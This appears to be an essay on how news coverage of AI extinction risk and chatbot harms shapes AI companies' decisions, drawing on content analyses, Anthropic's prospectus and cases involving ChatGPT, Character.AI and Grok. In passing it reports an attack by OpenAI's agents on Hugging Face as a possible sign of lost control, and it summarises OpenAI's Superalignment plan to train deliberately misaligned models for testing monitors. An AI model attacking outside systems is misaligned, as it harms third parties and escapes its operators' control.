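Coverage of product harm is just as hard to measure, because the study splits it across several categories. Emotional dependence on a chatbot comes under human-computer interaction, the least common category at 9.3%. Leaked data counts as a privacy risk, and humiliating sexual images count as malicious use, along with fraud and propaganda. The study therefore cannot show whether extinction or product harm received more coverage.

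It does give some idea of what outlets wrote within a category. When left-wing American outlets covered AI safety and failures, they tended to write about systems that lacked ability or had weak safeguards. Right-wing outlets focused on mass harm, loss of control and human extinction. This finding comes from reading examples rather than counting articles, but it fits the gap between 9.1% and 6.8% in the 27-country study. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same team drew both samples from the same news database over the same months.

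### Before and after ChatGPT

The three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied rarely mentioned extinction in the year before ChatGPT. They reported that "a few" articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence but gave no exact number. The number was probably ten or lower, because extinction is missing from their chart of every downside of AI that appeared in at least 5% of articles. Unforeseen risk or a "run-away train" appeared in 9%, and this category may include some related worries.

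Reporters' most common complaint was that AI did not work very well. Its shortcomings came up in 53% of the articles, concerns about power and regulation in 27%, and bias and inequality in 25%. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment, even though it was a common fear in the 2010s. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as hype.

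Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage on 18 news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The sites included the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, but no newspapers that require a subscription. The average number of AI articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the rise as tenfold. Even sixfold may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the six months before the release.

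Coverage also probably became more fearful after the release. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger, a group that includes crime and weapons, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase could be because articles mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave the software more chances to find such a frame. But danger also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and Warning frames became three times as common.

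Two people then read 400 of the sentences with danger frames, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the release and 64% of those from after it. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these were surely extinction warnings, but vague talk of "AI risks" would count as well.

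The closest measure of extinction coverage in this study is the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. Extinction warnings often concern AGI or something beyond it. Fifteen articles mentioned AGI before ChatGPT's release and 100 did afterwards, about 1.9% of articles in both periods. This measure is imperfect because an article can praise AGI without mentioning danger, or warn of extinction without using the term. The sample also ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it contains almost none of the reaction.

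### When the count rises and the share falls

The AGI figures show how two people can disagree about whether coverage has grown and both be right. The gap is wider in a hypothetical case where a group of newspapers publishes 1,000 articles about AI one year and 10,000 the next, while its articles about extinction rise from 50 to 300. A critic could say the papers printed six times as many extinction stories, and an editor could reply that such stories fell from 5% of AI coverage to 3%.

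For agenda-setting, which concerns how prominent an issue is in the news as a whole, the number of articles about extinction is more relevant than their share of AI coverage. If these newspapers publish 200,000 articles a year on all subjects, extinction has gone from 0.025% of their output to 0.15%. General readers are now much more likely to come across the subject, although it makes up a smaller part of what people who read only AI news see. Ryazanov and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss language that makes AI sound human, which became a little rarer within AI coverage even though a general reader was far more likely to encounter it.

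The share is more useful for testing the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes. But it is not enough on its own, because the other 9,700 articles could be about anything. Suppose that the same newspapers' reports of product harm rose from 200 to 3,000. They would then outnumber extinction articles by ten to one, up from four to one the year before, even though extinction coverage had grown sixfold. If the 9,700 were instead mostly about share prices and new gadgets, neither kind of danger would have gained much from the boom. Even a full breakdown could not prove that one subject had displaced another, because nobody can know what editors would otherwise have printed.

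### Who supplies the news

Before ChatGPT, critics of AI coverage usually complained that companies dominated it. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen reported for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism that nearly 60% of UK articles on AI were tied to industry products or announcements. A 2019 study by Brennen and others, summarised by Ryazanov and colleagues, found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Academics who worked with industry also got more attention than other academics.

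Later research points the same way. Vicsek and colleagues found that 155 of the 208 articles in their sample (75%) cited someone who worked for a company or was otherwise associated with one. Comparing this figure with the earlier 60% cannot show a rise, because the 75% counts articles by who was cited and the 60% by what prompted them.

Tone varied widely with the sources an article cited. Benefits outweighed costs in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Costs dominated in 56% of the articles that cited former employees of a company, 63% of those that cited politicians or officials, and seven of the eight that cited activists. The sources did not necessarily cause the tone, since a reporter planning a critical article will look for critics. The most grandiose claims for AI usually took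 up only a sentence or two and came from people developing the product.

Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT, a commercial product, made industry's dominance of the coverage worse. Frames about leadership, which mostly referred to executives, heads of state and lawmakers, became about 70% more common relative to other frames. Frames for statements, which appear when reporters quote people, rose by almost 40%. But the researchers did not record who was speaking, so they cannot say how much of the extra space went to companies rather than politicians.

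News dominated by industry can still cover extinction. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement, and an article about their warning relies on industry sources just as an article about a product launch does. Coxon, too, was a former employee, and former employees tend to appear as sources in critical articles. Industry's influence on the news can therefore produce both promotion and alarm, and the 2018 figure for products and announcements mainly measures promotion.

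### Searches, social media and September 2026

Data on what people search for are even more limited. Ryazanov and colleagues plotted Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" from October 2021 to October 2023. Searches jumped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the number of news articles followed the same pattern. The news did not necessarily prompt the searches, because many people were probably looking for the chatbot. Google also reports search interest relative to its peak, which is set at 100, so the data don't show how many people searched. Neither search term measures interest in extinction specifically.

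None of the four content analyses includes an article published after 2024, so they cannot show how much of the AI news in September 2026 concerned extinction. The social media figures for that month are mostly view totals for individual posts, above all Coxon's thread, and cannot be converted into a share without a total for all posts about AI. The number of news articles about extinction almost certainly rose sharply. It is less certain that their share rose as much, because the press also covered much other AI news, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

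A repeat of the 27-country study could easily miss the wave if it covered an equally long period. The 7.24% is an average over 34 months, so if the share had tripled for two of those weeks while the number of articles stayed constant, the average would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Researchers who want to measure coverage in September 2026 will need weekly figures from the same outlets, starting well before Coxon resigned.

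## How press attention reaches a company's decisions

Press coverage influences an AI company's decisions mainly by changing what other people do, and the pressure can come through five channels: staff and recruits, customers, investors, lawmakers and courts, and rival companies. Managers can ignore a bad article, but they depend on the first four groups and watch their rivals closely. Several of these channels are easy to trace in cases of product harm. The evidence on extinction warnings is thinner, and much of it comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive has explained how he thinks the pressure works and whose share prospectus lists bad publicity among its risks.

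### Staff and recruits

Heavy coverage of AI's dangers changes how employees feel about their work and how candidates compare job offers. Recruiters and heads of research notice first, because few people can build the most advanced models and several companies compete for them. Pressure from employees and candidates favours responses that employees can see, such as a safety team, more computing power for safety research or freedom to speak in public.

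In March 2026 Dario Amodei told investors that Anthropic's staff stayed because of its mission. According to Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026), he said that only two employees had gone straight to Meta after it recruited them, although it had offered people $100 million. He had good reason to tell investors that his staff were loyal, and employees who expected a stock market listing also had a financial reason to stay. By August he seemed less sure about new recruits. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic now asked candidates a blunt question about money in interviews, and that Amodei worried people were joining for the wrong reasons.

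Anthropic's listing in November made motives even harder to judge. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price. An employee that rich can easily afford to resign in protest, but she also lowers the value of her own shares if she frightens investors.

Extinction warnings probably influence staff more than customers or investors, because some of the people who issue them work at the companies. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he named commercial pressure as one reason companies carried on. Managers can't dismiss a colleague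 like that as uninformed. But if the most worried people resign or never apply, the remaining staff are less likely to object, and managers face less pressure.

### Customers

When the press reports that a chatbot has harmed someone, other customers wonder whether it could harm them. Sales and product staff hear these concerns first, followed by the lawyers who negotiate contracts. They tend to respond with new features, stricter settings and contractual promises.

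Amodei has argued that this demand helps safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his view that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that these qualities are also necessary to avoid disaster. But satisfying businesses and avoiding disaster are aims that overlap only in part, because a bank that wants a chatbot to follow instructions today could be satisfied with a model whose successors nobody knows how to control.

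Customers also have less reason to act on an extinction warning than on a warning about a harmful chatbot. A parent who cancels a subscription can protect her child from that chatbot but not from extinction, because a superintelligence built by any company would endanger everyone. She could still join a boycott on principle.

Boycotts in other industries give some idea of how press coverage affects companies' decisions. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined whether American companies conceded to boycotts that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Most did not, but companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received more media attention and when their sales or reputation had already been falling.

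The study therefore supports the idea that coverage matters, mostly for companies in a weak position, but it is weaker evidence that coverage causes companies to concede. Reporters may write more about boycotts that look likely to succeed, and the sample excludes boycotts that no major newspaper mentioned. King studied demands that a company could meet, such as withdrawing a product. An AI company that agreed not to build superintelligence would have to give up its main plan, so the rate of concessions should be much lower.

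### Investors

Coverage changes the costs investors expect the company to face. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst said that stories of AI "going rogue" point to an operational risk that grows as companies give AI agents access to real systems. He expected the risk to affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower product releases or lost trust among business customers. The finance chief and the board have to answer such worries, either by disclosing the risk, which costs little, or by spending more to reduce it.

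Anthropic published its prospectus, the document American companies must file before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives its length as 335 pages. Its plainest passage on publicity concerns disputes with the American government. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of two of them. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning that such measures could bring "adverse media coverage, public scrutiny, and negative perceptions" among customers, partners, employees and investors, however the disputes end.

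The prospectus also says that customers could delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute with the Pentagon, or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a separate warning that a failure to manage AI safety could damage the company's brand, business and financial results.

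These statements show which risks Anthropic and its lawyers thought worth disclosing, but they don't measure how much publicity matters. A company that has disclosed a risk is better protected if investors later sue, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common. The quoted warnings also link bad publicity to government action or safety failures, so they don't show that Anthropic expects to lose business because its own researchers talk about extinction.

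The September wave of coverage also does not explain why the subject is in the prospectus. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report in August that the prospectus would name public hostility to AI as a key risk. Two days after Coxon's thread, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* printed spoof risk factors, one of which offered "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring down civilisation. A draft from before 8 September would show whether the prospectus's actual wording changed after the thread.

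The final text does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk came up only briefly and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be true, because the passage is startling for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own staff say.

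Even frightened shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. They can still sell their shares, however. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), King and Sarah Soule compared the share prices of American corporations that faced protests from 1962 to 1990 with what the wider market would have predicted. Prices fell by up to about 1% around a protest, and by more when the protest drew more coverage. The effect was smaller for companies that had already received a lot of coverage, perhaps because investors had other information about them, as investors in the big AI companies do.

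Share prices don't always fall when a company acts cautiously. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that same day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so we can't conclude from the rise that investors approved of the delay.

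### Lawmakers and courts

Coverage helps lawmakers decide what to hold hearings on and gives officials a reason to open an inquiry. The general counsel and the policy staff are the first in the company to deal with this pressure. They favour responses they can show to an official or a judge, such as a written policy, an age limit or a record of tests. A lawmaker can use a warning about the future to support a bill, as Bernie Sanders did with Coxon's, but a court case usually requires a person who has already been injured and a company that arguably caused the injury.

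Political attention can also make it risky for a company to warn about AI. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its public positions and its executives' statements have attracted criticism from "influential political figures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the consequences the company fears, including investigations, rules applied to it but not to its rivals, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic says it expects to continue its political advocacy. A more timid company facing the same risks might stop talking about extinction without changing how it builds models.

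### Rival companies and the "race to the top"

Coverage of one company gives its rivals information about what the public, recruits and officials will reward or punish. Strategy and policy staff are likely to notice this information first, and it encourages companies to imitate each other. Amodei calls the hopeful version of this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and gains from it, giving others a selfish reason to copy it.

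He described the steps in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026. Anthropic becomes known for some practice, which he calls X. Candidates with several offers choose Anthropic partly because of X, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he wrote, those companies become "much more interested in X" after a few candidates do this. He added that something similar sometimes happens with customers or the media. He had made a stronger claim at a conference in 2024. Fore quotes him as saying that after five such messages the rival gets sick of it, and "before they know it, they have a team that's doing the same thing."

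In this account, press coverage may help make Anthropic known for X and may occasionally embarrass a rival, but recruits apply most of the pressure. Amodei doesn't say in the essay what X is or name a rival that adopted it, and a company can be "more interested" in a practice for years without adopting it. The messages are also a biased sample, because a rival hears from people who preferred Anthropic, while those who found its safety rules tiresome and went elsewhere have no reason to write.

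His best-known example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that other companies had followed it within months. The order of events fits his account. Dubach (2026) objects in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic's influence, because pressure from regulators could have led all the companies to write them. This alternative is serious because the British government asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two months after Anthropic's policy appeared.

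Mowshowitz raised further objections when he reviewed the essay in his thezvi newsletter. Recruits may mislead the rival companies they reject, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a motive to praise X whether or not she cares about it. The rejected company then overestimates how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good but dislikes the method.

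He is more worried about the harm that comes with the influence. Because Anthropic builds models at the frontier, it encourages rivals to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to be careful. He believes that even Anthropic's precautions are far too weak. If so, rivals that copy them will still be unsafe, and everyone will reach superintelligence sooner. He also reads Amodei as admitting that a company can still set an example from second place or level with the leader, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

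Whether these objections succeed depends mostly on how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic and how good its precautions are, and nobody has measured either. OpenAI, Google and others would surely have kept building larger models anyway, so Anthropic's contribution to the race may be modest. But that also makes it less plausible that the rest of the industry depends on its example.

Amodei answers critics by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. In October 2026 he said that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). That month, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, listed nine actions from the previous year that he said undermined Anthropic's safety commitments. *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Sukheja)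 reports both Calvin's list and Amodei's account.

Rivals sometimes copy a promise quickly. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, Anthropic committed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. By Mowshowitz's account, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A few hours after the November essay, OpenAI's leaders published a statement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The speed shows that OpenAI was either paying attention or already had a statement ready. A statement is easier to copy than employee-like access, which requires a company to give up privacy for months.

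### Announcements that leave practice unchanged

Research on other industries suggests that companies very often respond to bad publicity with announcements. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts that activists announced between 1990 and 2005. They found that companies made significantly more "prosocial claims", statements advertising their good deeds or values, after a boycott began than before it. The increase was larger when the boycott received more media attention, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had made many such claims before.

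McDonnell and King interpret the claims as a way to dilute the bad news. A company under boycott for its treatment of workers might announce a gift to a children's hospital, which gives reporters something favorable to cover without changing how the company treats its workers. Their study does not show that the gifts were fake or that the companies never conceded to a boycott. If AI companies behave similarly, the ones with the best reputation for safety are likely to publish the most about safety after a wave of alarming coverage, whether or not they have changed anything.

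Sociologists call a gap between formal policy and daily work "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt policies because outsiders expect them, and then shield their ordinary work from those policies. James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested the idea on large American corporations in the 1980s in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). Investors liked companies to buy back their own shares, so boards announced buyback programmes, but some companies then bought few shares or none. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board, and where the company had decoupled policy from practice before or had ties to companies that had.

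Share purchases suit this kind of research because outsiders can compare the announcement with the company's accounts. Safety frameworks are much harder to check, because the company that promises safeguards for a dangerous model also runs many of the tests that determine whether the model counts as dangerous. Announcing a framework is therefore poor evidence on its own that anything inside the company has changed. The framework may still matter, since employees and reporters can quote it when the company breaks it.

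### Product harms: three cases

Changes to a chatbot are easier to check, and outsiders can date most of the steps that led to them.

| Case | First major report | Lawsuits | Official action | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and teenagers | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | State attorneys general write to AI companies, 25 August; federal inquiry, 11 September; Senate hearing, 16 September | Parental controls promised 26 August, released 29 September |
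| Character.AI and minors | 23 October 2024 | 22 October and 9 December 2024; more in September 2025 | Texas investigation, 12 December 2024; federal inquiry, 11 September 2025; California law, 13 October; Senate bill, 28 October | Warnings and filters, October 2024; separate model for teenagers, December 2024; ban on open-ended chat announced 29 October 2025, in force by 25 November |
| Grok and sexual images | 2 January 2026 | 15 January | British regulator contacts X, 5 January, and opens investigation, 12 January; California investigation, 14 January | Image tool on X limited to subscribers, 9 January; edits of real people restricted, 14 January |

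Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and *The New York Times* published a long report by Kashmir Hill on the same day. OpenAI said in a post that day that it would soon introduce parental controls. On 2 September it promised them within a month, and it released them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

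Two events came too late to have prompted OpenAI's promise, though they may have discouraged the company from missing its deadline. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. Five days later, Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to the Senate. The letter from 44 state attorneys general on 25 August did come before the promise, and it was itself partly a response to press reports about Meta's chatbots.

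The lawsuit and the newspaper report appeared together, so timing can't separate their effects. OpenAI wrote in its post that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis made it important to share more now, which suggests that publicity and the lawsuit affected when it spoke. OpenAI released the controls within five weeks, so it may already have been working on them, but only internal records could show whether it was.

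Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, shows the difference between early and later pressure more clearly. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024, and *The New York Times* reported the case the next day. The company responded at once by adding messages that directed users to a suicide helpline, tighter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour of use. In December, days after two more families sued in Texas, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

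Teenagers could still talk to the characters after these measures. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s only a year later. In between, a federal judge had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. Two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before the company announced its ban. The company cited both news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. By its own account, minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban was costly but did not threaten most of its business.

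Small changes accompanied the first burst of coverage, and the large change followed a year of growing legal risk. Still, coverage of Garcia's case probably helped other families recognise what had happened to their children and find a lawyer, and it gave lawmakers a case to cite. The coverage also depended on the lawsuit, because the conversations that reporters quoted came from the complaint.

In the Grok case, a product changed before anyone sued. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and users of the social network X could ask it to alter photographs other people had posted. From late December 2025, many asked it to undress women, and some to undress children. Reuters reported this on 2 January 2026. xAI answered reporters' requests for comment with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

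On 5 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until the 9th to explain. On the 9th, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, which a British government spokesman called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general opened another on the 14th. Later that day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the next day over images of herself, so her lawsuit can't have caused the change.

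A company that insults reporters but changes its product after regulators act presumably fears the regulators more. But Ofcom learned of the images from public complaints and press reports, not from its own inspection, and it contacted X three days after the Reuters report. The coverage probably led officials to act sooner, and if they had not acted, X might have stopped at the subscription limit or done nothing.

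In all three cases, coverage seems to have mainly affected how soon the company responded, while how much the company changed seems to have depended mainly on the threat of legal penalties. This judgement rests only on cases that became famous. Companies presumably receive many complaints that lead to neither an article nor a repair, and nobody has compared those with the famous cases.

### Why extinction warnings are different

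Each product-harm case had at least one named victim, but nobody has yet suffered the harm that Coxon warned about. A senator could question Adam Raine's father, and a manager who refused to act would have had to explain the refusal to Adam's parents.

A victim also makes a legal claim possible. The Raines could argue that OpenAI had designed a defective product that contributed to their son's death. No court could award damages for an extinction that hasn't happened, and no one would be left to sue if it did. Insurers can charge careless companies more to cover ordinary harms, long before a case reaches court. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News.

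Engineers can also change the feature that caused a harm and keep the rest of the product. OpenAI, for example, added parental controls to ChatGPT and continued to sell it. An extinction warning, by contrast, concerns future models' ability to act and to improve themselves, which is close to what the companies are trying to build and what investors are paying for. Companies can take partial measures, such as testing models before release or limiting what an AI agent can access, but experts disagree about which would be enough.

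Finally, outsiders can check whether a product change works. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, got around ChatGPT's new parental controls in about five minutes. Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced its restrictions and still obtained sexualised images from 45 of the 55 requests in their first round. Regulators and lawyers can use such results, and they make announcing a change that doesn't work risky. By contrast, outsiders can't confirm how long Anthropic delayed its training because, as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company saw the original start date.

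Some events fall between the two kinds. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 had a named victim, a date and a technical record, and it resembled, on a small scale, what people fear from more capable systems. Reporters could cover it as an ordinary security breach or as an early sign of lost control. Courts and customers can put pressure on a company over such an incident in ways they can't over a forecast, even if the coverage is mostly about what more capable systems might do.

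## Whether attention led to safety teams, 2014 to early 2026

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI risk before the press paid it much attention, and they set up their first safety bodies for their own reasons. In 2023, the year of the heaviest coverage before 2026, the leading companies announced several more within four months. Coverage may well have affected when they made these announcements and how boldly they worded them, but governments were asking for much the same things. The case for press influence is strongest for May 2024, when OpenAI responded to bad publicity about its departing safety staff with measures that required little of the company.

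### Founders who were already worried

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met at a lecture Legg gave on AI safety, and they started the company in 2010. According to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety*, Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI systems would be cleverer than people and might start to threaten them. The press wrote little about AI at the time, so public alarm can hardly have prompted either man.

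Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for roughly $500 million. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said the deal reportedly required Google to create an ethics board. Mallaby adds that the terms ruled out military uses of the technology and put the oversight committee outside Google's corporate leadership. The famous warnings about AI came later that year. Elon Musk called it humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Coverage of these warnings cannot have caused the ethics board requirement, because DeepMind had already negotiated it.

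Google did not use the board to win over the public either. In January 2017, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to name the members or say what they discussed. A year earlier, Hassabis had told the newspaper only that the board existed, was "progressing very well" and dealt with confidential matters. A company that wanted good publicity from a safety board would presumably have said who was on it. But secrecy also made the board easy to neglect. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis privately pressed Google's leaders for an independent board from 2016 to 2019.

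In 2019 publicity led Google to close another board, an eight-member council it had created for advice on matters such as biased algorithms and military work. Outlets including Vox reported a growing dispute over several of the members, and Google cancelled the council after barely more than a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). No safety body of the period shows a clearer effect of public pressure, though here the effect was to close the body.

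OpenAI is a harder case, because Musk helped to create both the coverage and the organisation. His lawsuit against OpenAI made the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong forum post, collects them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email OpenAI published.

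The emails discuss the press mainly as a way to attract staff. Musk wanted the launch announcement to make the public "root for us" and to promise $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. Three days before the launch, he told Altman that the opening lines mattered because the press would quote them, and that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". These internal documents suggest that the company was initiating press coverage. OpenAI (2015) announced the $1 billion on 11 December, adding that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

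In one exchange the founders did react to published criticism. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a blog post that questioned whether it was safe to make powerful AI open to everyone. Within an hour of receiving it, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to powerful AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". They spelled out their plan in private, but there is no sign that the blog post changed it.

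When the lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Musk gave his reasons again. He said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said he had tried to warn President Obama in 2015.

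This testimony served Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose, and the jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)). The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out. They also support Musk on the main point, that the founders feared Google more than they feared public opinion.

In an interview with Persuasion, Mallaby describes the early talks as an attempt to be "more safe than DeepMind". According to his book on Hassabis, quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard DeepMind's plans, and then backed a competitor. So DeepMind's safety oversight may have done more to bring about OpenAI than any newspaper did. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 could still have affected OpenAI's size by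 helping it find donors and recruits.

DeepMind and OpenAI both had researchers working on technical safety by about 2016, though neither publicized it much. DeepMind launched a more public unit, Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that people who build technology must take responsibility for its social effects. Coverage of AI was growing at the time, but DeepMind also had a more specific reason to act. In July, the British data protection regulator had found that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. That scandal, which concerned harm from a product, seems a likelier prompt than Hawking's statements about AI.

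Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has since said they believed that models would keep improving as they grew and that somebody had to work on safety at the same time. The press hardly mentioned extinction then, as Vicsek and colleagues' sample from 2021 and 2022 showed. The founders also gave up good jobs at the leading company in the field, so publicity is a poor explanation for their decision.

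### The crowded months of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May.

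The companies' announcements followed quickly. OpenAI introduced its Superalignment team on 5 July. On 21 July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and on 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October.

None of the leading companies agreed to the pause, the most demanding request anyone had made. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he didn't present the delay as a concession to the letter, which he criticized for lacking technical detail.

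OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Companies trained their models partly on human judgments of the models' answers, a method that fails once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team therefore planned to build an AI about as capable as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the work. The team would also use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and train some misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them. OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "human extinction". It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

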